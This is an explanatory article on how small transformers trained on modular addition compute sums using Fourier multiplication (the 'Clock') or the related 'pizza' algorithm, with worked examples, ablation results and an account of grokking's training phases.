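# The Fourier multiplication algorithm in transformers trained on modular addition

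## How does the algorithm add two numbers?

A small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, can learn to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It converts each number into several angles, adds the corresponding angles, and scores every possible answer by how closely its angles match the sums. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered this procedure from a trained network's weights, the numbers set during training, and named it Fourier multiplication.

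Training on examples produced the procedure, so researchers had to reverse-engineer it from the trained weights and the activations, which are the values that pass through the network as it runs. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P, the modulus. Telling time on a 12-hour clock uses P = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With P = 113, the sum of 50 and 70 is 120, which leaves a remainder of 7.

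The full addition table modulo 113 has only 12,769 entries, so a network of modest size could store it. The task became interesting when networks were trained on part of the table and had to predict the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on partial tables for a dozen operations, including modular addition. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their most striking run, which used half of the table for division modulo 97 as training data, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. They called this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

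Two side observations in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" mattered for later work. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other changes tested. In a plot of the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay along a ring. The paper did not explain what computation the ring served.

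### The network

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a sequence of layers that all add their results to a shared running total. Each token, or item of input, starts as a learned vector called its embedding. Attention heads then move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to put on each token and adds the weighted mix of their contents to the destination token. The MLP layer comes next and consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative value with zero. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into logits, one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

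The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied has one attention layer and one MLP layer. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and it produces the answer at the position of the equals sign, so attention has to bring a and b there before the network can combine them. The vectors have 128 entries, the attention layer has 4 heads, and the MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons.

The network was trained on 30 percent of all pairs, about 3,830, and the rest were held out for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, using AdamW, a standard method for adjusting weights, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon fitted every training pair, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

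### From numbers to angles and back

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn returns to the same point, so the sum is automatically taken modulo 113. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the algorithm as a series of rotations. Each input is represented by a rotation, and the two are combined into a rotation for their sum. The algorithm then rotates back by each candidate answer c, and only the correct one exactly undoes the combined rotation.

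Neighboring numbers need not be one step apart on the circle. For any whole number k, the number a can sit at the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}.$$

Here k is the frequency, the number of full turns the angle makes as a runs through the 113 numbers. Frequencies k and 113 − k have the same cosines, which leaves 56 distinct ones. The trained network uses five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. It does the same computation for each in parallel.

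The embedding represents a as the angle $w_k a$, stored as two numbers, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. It does the same for b. The network doesn't have to compute these sines and cosines, because the embedding is a lookup table with one row per number, and training only has to fill the rows with suitable values.

**Attention and MLP.** The angle of the sum comes from two school identities. With $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\phi$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $\theta + \phi$ is the angle of the sum, they read:

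$$\cos(\theta + \phi) = \cos\theta \, \cos\phi - \sin\theta \, \sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta + \phi) = \sin\theta \, \cos\phi + \cos\theta \, \sin\phi$$

(When Nanda and colleagues introduce the algorithm, they misprint the first line, with a second $\cos(w_k a)$ in place of $\cos(w_k b)$, but they print it correctly later.) Each term on the right multiplies a factor that depends on a by one that depends on b. A matrix can only form weighted sums of its inputs, so these products must come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Nanda and colleagues attribute them to the attention and MLP layers jointly.

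An attention head multiplies the content it moves by an attention weight. In this network the weight also varies with a and b, so the head's output contains products of their sines and cosines. Two of the four heads work this way, each at a single frequency. The other two together amplify the plain sines and cosines of all five frequencies but contribute no products, so the MLP layer must supply the products at the remaining three frequencies.

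ReLU neurons don't multiply their inputs either, but applying a function with a bend in it to a sum can have a similar effect. For example, squaring $x+y$ gives $x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, which contains the product $xy$. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) built a small network without attention and proved that it solves modular addition exactly if its neurons square their inputs. The same construction is slightly inexact with ReLU neurons. Researchers disagree about whether all networks of this general type combine their inputs as the two identities prescribe.

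**Output matrices.** For each candidate answer c, a third identity compares c with the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This also looks like multiplication, but c is not an input. For a given candidate, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, and constants can sit in a matrix as weights. The matrix in question is the neuron-logit map, the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding, which carries neuron activations directly to the logits. It also adds up the frequencies:

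$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The $\alpha_k$ are positive coefficients, one for each key frequency. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. Nanda and colleagues supported this account by measuring the weights and activations and by running ablations, which remove or replace part of a network's computation.

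The name can puzzle a newcomer, since the task is addition. "Fourier" refers to the practice of writing a function as a sum of sines and cosines, and "multiplication" to the products in the first two identities. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the compact version: adding angles corresponds to multiplying complex numbers. If $e^{iw_k a}$ stands for the point on the circle at angle $w_k a$, then

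$$e^{iw_k a} \cdot e^{iw_k b} = e^{iw_k(a+b)}.$$

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) renamed the algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because an everyday clock is the case P = 12 and k = 1. They also identify multiplication as its essential operation. Both names are in use, and the description remains the standard one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses it to summarize what grokked networks compute, including the sum of cosines that peaks at c = a + b.

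### A worked sum

Take 50 + 70 at frequency 14. The number 50 sits at 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn. Six full turns use up 678 of them, which leaves 22, or about 70.1 degrees. The number 70 sits at 980 steps, which leaves 76 after eight turns, or about 242.1 degrees. The embedding therefore supplies a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940 for 50, and a cosine of −0.468 and a sine of −0.884 for 70. The identities give

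cos: (0.341 × −0.468) − (0.940 × −0.884) = 0.672

sin: (0.940 × −0.468) + (0.341 × −0.884) = −0.741

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2 degrees, or 98 steps. The number 7 is also at 98 steps, since 14 × 7 = 98. The network never computed 120 or subtracted 113 from it. For c = 7, the third identity gives 0.672² + 0.741², which is 1. For c = 15, which is at 97 steps, it gives 0.998.

The network repeats the same computation for the other four frequencies. Each cosine has its own coefficient in the trained network, but with all of them set to 1, the scores for four candidate answers are as follows.

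| Frequency | Answer 7 (correct) | Answer 8 (off by 1) | Answer 15 (off by 8) | Answer 23 (off by 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

(For frequency 52 at an offset of 16, Nanda and colleagues print −0.56. The value is about −0.65.)

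The correct answer, 7, scores 5. The best of the 112 wrong answers are 23 and 104, which are off by 16 in opposite directions and score 2.59. The answer 8 is off by only one but scores far lower. Numerical closeness matters little because the score depends on where a candidate lands on five differently wound circles. Since the scores depend only on a + b − c, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59 for every pair of inputs.

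### Why several frequencies

One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer. With frequency 14 alone, the answer 7 scores 1 and everything else scores less. But the margin is small, since 15 and 112, which are off by 8 in opposite directions, both score 0.998.

No single frequency clearly separates the right answer from all the wrong ones. Since 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the 113 numbers over the same 113 positions on the circle, so some wrong answer always lands one position away from the right one and scores 0.998. Which wrong answer this is depends on the frequency. It is off by 8 at frequency 14, by 11 at 41, by 35 at 42, by 42 at 35 and by 50 at 52. Adding the cosines helps because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. At an offset of 8, frequency 14 is almost at its peak and frequency 35 is almost at its lowest point, so the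 two nearly cancel. An offset of 16 is harder, because frequencies 14, 35 and 42 are all high there, and only frequency 52 pulls the total down by much. At the right answer all five cosines peak together, which Nanda and colleagues describe as constructive interference.

A wide margin matters because training converts logits into probabilities and penalizes the network for any probability on wrong answers. A gap of 0.0015 between the two highest logits makes those answers almost equally probable. Five frequencies at coefficient 1 provide a gap of 2.41, and frequency 14 alone would need a coefficient of more than 1,500 to match it. Large coefficients need large weights, which weight decay penalizes. According to Pearce and colleagues, their own network came to use several frequencies because this lowered its error without raising its weights.

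How many frequencies are enough? McCracken and colleagues answer this for an idealized network whose logits are a plain sum of m cosines, as in the worked sum, at frequencies drawn at random. For a modulus n, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Here δ is the margin required per frequency, between 0 and 1. With n = 113, even odds and δ = 0.1, the formula gives four frequencies. A modulus ten times larger needs six, and one a hundred times larger needs eight. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and when McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. They found single-frequency solutions only rarely, and only at the edge of the range of training settings they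 searched.

The formula doesn't determine which frequencies a network will use, and there seems to be nothing special about 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same network four more times from different random starting weights, each run ended with a different set of three or four frequencies.

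## How do we know the network uses it, and what did that reveal about grokking?

Many procedures give correct sums modulo 113, so we can't tell which one a network uses from its correct answers alone. Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence of Fourier multiplication in the network's weights and activations, then altered the network to test whether its performance depended on what they found.

### Waves in the weights

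A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each frequency. An arbitrary embedding would have its strength spread over all 56 frequencies, but the trained one has noticeable strength at only six, and the later layers make significant use of only five, the key frequencies. These frequencies also appear later in the network. Across all pairs of inputs, one head's attention weight repeats at frequency 35 and one neuron's activation at frequency 42. Of the 12,769 components in the Fourier transform of the logits over both inputs, only 20 are significant in size, and these are the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency.

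Such regularity is unlikely to arise by chance, but Nanda and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. It shows which quantities the network works with, but not what the network does with them.

### Reading the sum off the neurons

The neuron-logit map provides more direct evidence. It has a row of 512 weights for each of the 113 candidate answers, and in principle these rows could be unrelated. In the trained network, the row for candidate c is very nearly

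$$\sum_k \cos(w_k c)\, u_k + \sin(w_k c)\, v_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed lists of 512 neuron weights, one pair for each key frequency. These ten lists reproduce the matrix with a residual under 0.55 percent of its size, so the matrix has a rank of about 10. (The MLP's input also reaches the output by a bypass, but cutting the bypass leaves accuracy unchanged.)

If the network follows the algorithm, weighting the neurons by $u_k$ should give a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and weighting them by $v_k$ should give a multiple of the sine. At frequency 14, with $\theta$ and $\phi$ again for the angles of a and b, the first total is close to

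$$44.6\cos\theta\cos\phi - 43.6\sin\theta\sin\phi.$$

The identity for the cosine of a sum requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. A single multiple of $\cos(\theta+\phi)$ reproduces 93.2 percent of the variation in this total, a share known as the variance explained. Across the ten totals, the share ranges from 93.2 to 98.2 percent. At the output, the sum of five cosines has only five coefficients fitted to about 1.4 million logits, yet it explains 95 percent of their variance.

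The MLP layer therefore supplies the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and the logits come from them. But these totals run over all 512 neurons, so they don't show how the neurons produce the result.

### Inside the heads and neurons

For each attention head, the weight on the first number closely follows a formula:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + f(a) - f(b), \qquad \text{where } f(x) = \alpha\cos(w_k x) + \beta\sin(w_k x)$$

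Here α and β are constants for that head, and the fit explains about 98 to 99 percent of the variance. The two heads that form products have attention weights at frequencies 35 and 52, and each moves content almost entirely at the same frequency as its attention weights. The two that amplify both have attention weights at frequency 42, with nearly opposite coefficients, so when one puts more weight on a, the other puts about that much less. Since both move the same content, these variations cancel. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads make up for it.

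A degree-2 polynomial fitted to each neuron, which is a weighted sum of the sines and cosines at one frequency and of products of two of them, explains more than 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The frequencies also stay separate on the way to the output. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency.

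This is the least conclusive part of the evidence. It leaves out 79 neurons, and matching a neuron's output with a polynomial doesn't explain how ReLU produced it. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP works internally, and later researchers challenged the degree-2 description.

### Taking the network apart

A formula can fit an activation closely and still miss the part that matters for the answer. Ablations test for this by measuring the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The loss is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right answer, and about 4.73 when it guesses evenly among 113 answers.

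| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of the summed angles in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

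Removing any one key frequency from the logits raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does not raise it. Keeping only the key-frequency components lowers the loss by 70 percent.

The absolute change behind that percentage is small because the original loss was already close to zero, but its direction is still informative. If the network also relied on a second method at other frequencies, removing those frequencies should have increased the loss. Instead, they contributed only noise. However, any procedure that produces the same five cosines would pass the tests on the logits, regardless of how the neurons computed them. The ablations therefore support the account of the output more strongly than the account of the multiplication.

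### Other networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on their four other runs of the same network. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it, as in the main network.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the share of pairs used for training, the number of layers and the modulus. In 20 of these 21 networks, the sum of cosines explained between 84 and 99 percent of the variance in the logits. The exception, trained on 80 percent of the pairs, used only two key frequencies. The sum explained 64 percent of the variance in its logits, although the network got more than 99.95 percent of the test pairs right. They concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalized used some variant of the algorithm.

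The formula fit less well for networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. It explained 71 to 74 percent of the variance when dropout switched off a fifth of the neurons at a time, and 86 to 89 percent when dropout switched off half. The embeddings of these networks also spread over many more frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks needed longer training and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of what it computes.

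### Restricted and excluded loss

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They saved the network at many points and measured, in two ways, how much it depended on the key frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after keeping only the constant term and the cosine and sine terms of the summed angles at the key frequencies in the logits. If it is low, the Fourier algorithm gives good answers on its own.

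Excluded loss does the reverse. It is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key-frequency terms. A network that depends on the algorithm should do badly without these terms, but one that has only memorized should hardly be affected, because memorized answers should spread over all frequencies.

### Three phases of training

For the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. The network is memorizing the training data, and its improvement does not depend on the key frequencies.

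From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training loss and test loss stay flat, but restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises. The rise in excluded loss means that the network's answers on the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable procedure. The sum of the squared weights falls during the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

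Test loss drops suddenly in the third phase, cleanup, which lasts from epoch 9,400 to about epoch 14,000. By then excluded loss has leveled off. The weights shrink sharply, and the embedding and the neuron-logit map become more concentrated on a few frequencies. The network can now answer the training pairs either by memorization or with the Fourier algorithm, and weight decay removes memorization because it requires larger weights.

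The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual process. During circuit formation, the logits combine the output of the developing algorithm with memorized answers, which don't help on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in these half-trained networks, accuracy improved before the unaltered network had generalized. The same three phases appeared in the four other runs. Memorization ended near epoch 1,400 in all four, but the later phases came at different times.

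Why would weight decay favor the algorithm? Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorization needs more weight for every additional training pair, while the algorithm costs the same however many pairs there are. Their other experiments fit this idea:

- With 60 percent of the pairs or more, the network generalized without delay. With 10 or 20 percent, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.
- With modulus 53, which has only 2,809 pairs to memorize, networks never generalized at the original weight decay but did so at five times that value.
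- Without weight decay, the main network never generalized. Excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that no circuit formed.

Weight decay and dropout both produced grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

These measures depend on the key frequencies, which are identified from the finished network and so are unknown during training. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. But they acknowledge that they still cannot predict when the jump will happen. Their measures show that the network is making progress but give no threshold at which it will generalize.

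### Why training finds waves

Weight decay can explain why a network with two solutions drops the memorized one, but not why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simpler network, with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. The modulus was 23, and for this part of the work the network trained on all 529 pairs.

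A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of each of the 11 possible frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the strength of the wave in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let φ and ψ be the phases of the two waves, meaning how far each is shifted. While all weights are small, the strengths grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2P\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx P\alpha^2\cos D,$$

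with $D = 2\phi - \psi$. The phase φ counts twice because the neuron receives two inputs, each shifted by φ, so the wave for their sum is shifted by 2φ. The output wave has to match that shift, and training moves D toward zero.

The growth rates increase with the strengths, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. The frequencies in a neuron don't affect one another at this stage. One outgrows the rest, usually one that started relatively strong and well aligned. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine the outcome. They proved that if all frequencies start at equal strength, the best-aligned one very probably comes to dominate. The proof assumes small starting weights, training on every pair, and neurons that square their inputs. In experiments with ReLU neurons, they saw nearly the same pattern, with small traces of other frequencies.

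This explains why a single neuron settles on one frequency, but not why the transformer as a whole keeps only five of 56 frequencies, since the smaller network kept all 11 of its own.

The analysis also starts by splitting the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. While the weights are small, the direction of training depends mainly on simple statistics, such as how often each answer occurs with each second input when the first input is fixed. In modular addition, fixing a = 5 makes the answer equal to b moved five places around the circle. The statistics therefore amount to shifts, and shifting a wave gives another wave of the same frequency. In linear algebra terms, the Fourier waves are the common eigenvectors of all the shifts, so each frequency can grow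 or shrink almost independently.

The same reasoning applies to XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers. Its statistics imply a different family of patterns, the Hadamard basis, and Wang and colleagues found those patterns in trained networks. This is good evidence for the theory, because it predicted a structure other than the familiar waves.

In their account, weight decay also shrinks most neurons toward zero. A neuron lasts only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to outpace the decay. Their main experiments kept the original work's modulus of 113 but used a network with one hidden layer of GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU. They trained it on 80 percent of the pairs, after replacing a tenth of the training labels at random. They don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

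### How early the algorithm appears, and where

He and colleagues also trained their small network on 75 percent of the pairs with a weight decay of 2, and it grokked. By the end of memorization, many neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with remnants of the others. Weight decay then removed these remnants while training continued to strengthen the dominant frequency, and test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay slowly completed the cleanup. On this account, the memorizing solution is a rough version of the Fourier solution. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found no use of the final key frequencies in their transformer during memorization. Differences between the settings could matter, since their transformer showed no delay between memorization and generalization when it trained on such a large share of the pairs.

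*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found more evidence that the algorithm begins to form before the network generalizes. The network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30 percent of the pairs modulo 97. When 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, it never generalized and got only 0.40 percent of unseen pairs right, less than guessing would. Swaroop then took each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases and used them to build a new network, with perfect square waves as input weights and perfect cosines as output weights. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8 percent accuracy. With correct labels, the same procedure reached about 85 percent accuracy when applied to a network that had memorized its training pairs but still got every unseen pair wrong.

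Swaroop's conclusion that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present is partly right, but the rebuilding itself supplies clean waves and gives every neuron the same strength. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had learned, accuracy at the point of memorization fell to between 37 and 63 percent. The networks had largely learned the frequencies and phases by then, but they did not yet have a working algorithm. Their input weights also followed square waves, unlike the transformer's embedding, which followed smooth ones.

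None of this shows where in a transformer the change happens. Restricted and excluded loss can't show this either, because they use only the logits, and different internal changes can affect the logits in the same way. *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) compared small transformers shortly before and after they generalized. These had two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and used modulus 47. Yang replaced the outputs of different combinations of components to estimate how much each component contributed, then subtracted the change in matched networks that had too little data to generalize.

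The embeddings, attention layers and MLP layers all became more useful for unseen pairs, by similar amounts. Yang also found that attention contributed more than the MLP layers to the training answers even at the point of memorization, contrary to a proposal that the MLP layers memorize first and attention takes over later. In the first attention layer, terms at five frequencies accounted for 67 to 92 percent of the gain, depending on how Yang replaced the outputs. Most of the effect of these terms on the answer passed through the MLP layer of the second block, which the original one-layer transformer doesn't have.

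## Do similar networks use a different "pizza" algorithm?

Fourier multiplication needs products of sines and cosines, and attention is one place where a transformer can form them. Zhong and colleagues prevented attention from doing this by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 with constant attention, which only adds the two embeddings. The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned to add. They concluded that it used a different procedure, which they named the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle instead of along its edge.

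### Halfway between two numbers

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of the straight line between 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock, which is the right sum. The midpoint between 3 and 11, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 1, and twice 1 is 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the other sums has its own line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The areas nearest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

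| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Direction of midpoint | Distance from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 2 | 7 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 3 and 11 | 2 | 1 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the center, where all the lines cross.

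To see this in the formulas, let $s = w_k(a+b)/2$ be half the sum of the two angles and $r = w_k(a-b)/2$ half their difference. The two angles are then s + r and s − r, and averaging the embeddings gives the midpoint's two coordinates:

$$\frac{\cos(s+r) + \cos(s-r)}{2} = \cos r \cos s, \qquad \frac{\sin(s+r) + \sin(s-r)}{2} = \cos r \sin s.$$

The midpoint lies in direction s, or in the opposite direction if cos r is negative, as it is for 3 and 11. The network needs 2s, the full sum of the angles. Doubling also removes the ambiguity, because opposite directions have the same double. Absolute values come close to doing this:

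$$|\cos s| - |\sin s| \approx \cos 2s.$$

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than 0.17. Applied to the coordinates of the midpoint, the same subtraction gives

$$|\cos r \cos s| - |\cos r \sin s| \approx |\cos r| \cos(w_k(a+b)).$$

Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, since |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output matrix then compares the result with each candidate, just as in the Clock. Apart from a coefficient for each frequency, the logits are

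$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is the same for every candidate c, so at a single frequency it doesn't change which answer scores highest. But it shrinks that answer's lead over the others, and removes the lead entirely when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle.

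### How several circles help

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but when the modulus is 59 the factor can still drop to 0.027. The constant-attention network had three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite at frequency 17, so their factor there is only 0.027, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The other circles can therefore identify the answer when one fails. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the errors occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts.

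They also found that each main circle had a companion. Two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are in the same place at twice that frequency, so a companion at the doubled frequency works best where the main circle is weakest. It contributes

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which favors the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite and counts against it when they are close together. In the finished network the companions hardly mattered, since accuracy without them was still 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they help early in training and that weight decay later makes them less important.

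### Testing for a pizza

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare this network, Model A, with Model B, a standard transformer with learned attention. (One section of their paper opens with the two labels swapped.)

Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, changing either one has the same effect. The measure is the average similarity of the two effects, and 100 percent means they always point in the same direction.

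Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues treat values below 0.4 as typical of the pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
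|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A's nearly symmetric gradients are limited evidence for the pizza algorithm. Constant attention adds the embeddings before the MLP layer, so the gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever the neurons did next. Comparing the formulas gives stronger evidence. With one circle of Model A isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in all 205,379 logits, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

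### Between the two architectures

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions to find where one algorithm replaces the other. Their "attention rate" is the proportion of learned attention, from 0 for fully constant to 1 for fully learned. In networks with 128-entry embeddings, the two measures changed fairly sharply from indicating pizza to indicating Clock as the rate increased.

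Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention, which still supplies only one weight per token in each head. After several tries at width 1,024, they found a network with fully learned attention that counted as a pizza on both measures, so learned attention doesn't guarantee a Clock.

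These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34 percent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In the others, plots of the embeddings showed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues attribute such shapes to plotting a wave of one frequency against a wave of another. This accounts for many of the curves, but it doesn't fully explain why so few networks passed the test for circles, because the test evaluates each of the four main directions of the embedding separately and a network with pure waves of different frequencies would still pass.

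### Rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP layer doubles the angle, mostly by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how its neurons do this. They studied transformers with constant attention, also modulo 59. (They describe the attention rate the wrong way round, with 1 for constant attention.)

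In their main network, each neuron receives mostly a single wave, shifted by some phase φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. He and colleagues later showed how training can produce this doubling. The phases are spread over the whole circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right] \cos(w_k c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

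The identity works because ReLU sets the negative parts of the wave to zero, which turns it into a sum of a constant, the original wave, a wave of twice the frequency, and smaller waves of higher frequency. Multiplying by the output wave and averaging over all phases cancels everything except the wave of twice the frequency, which depends on the full sum of the angles. The midpoint's distance from the center multiplies the whole result, which gives the pizza factor.

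A network has only finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width is set by the neuron's weights.

Yip and colleagues treated the MLP layer as approximating an integral with rectangles, which let them check it without trying every input. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and worked with |x|/2, since the x/2 part integrates to zero. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits the gap between the curve and the top of each rectangle. Adding up these limits, plus an allowance for phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives an error bound that holds for all inputs. The computation required grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of input pairs.

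The bounds ranged from 48 to 70 percent of the size of the integral at the network's four key frequencies. The actual errors, measured by trying every input, were only 3 to 5 percent. The bounds are loose, but any value below 100 percent means the explanation captures something about the weights. The bounds don't guarantee that the network's answers are correct, because they leave out parts of the logits.

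Other networks followed the pattern less consistently. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in total. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and 78 of those 100 showed a clear doubling of the phase at every key frequency.

### Pizza neurons with clock logits

When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network, the clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance and the pizza formula only 86 percent, although the network had constant attention. For the part of the logits that came from the absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99 percent and the clock formula 85 percent.

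The difference came from weaker waves in the neurons' inputs, usually at twice the main frequency. Their contribution has the same form as the companion circles' contribution, so it strengthens the right answer where the pizza is weakest. This largely removes the dependence on a − b and makes the logits look like those of a Clock.

Zhong and colleagues removed the companions when they isolated a single circle, which helps explain why the pizza formula fitted so well in their test. They also used a weight decay of 2, compared with 0.01 for Yip and colleagues, and the stronger decay may have left Model A with weaker companions. In any case, logits that fit the clock formula don't show that attention multiplied anything.

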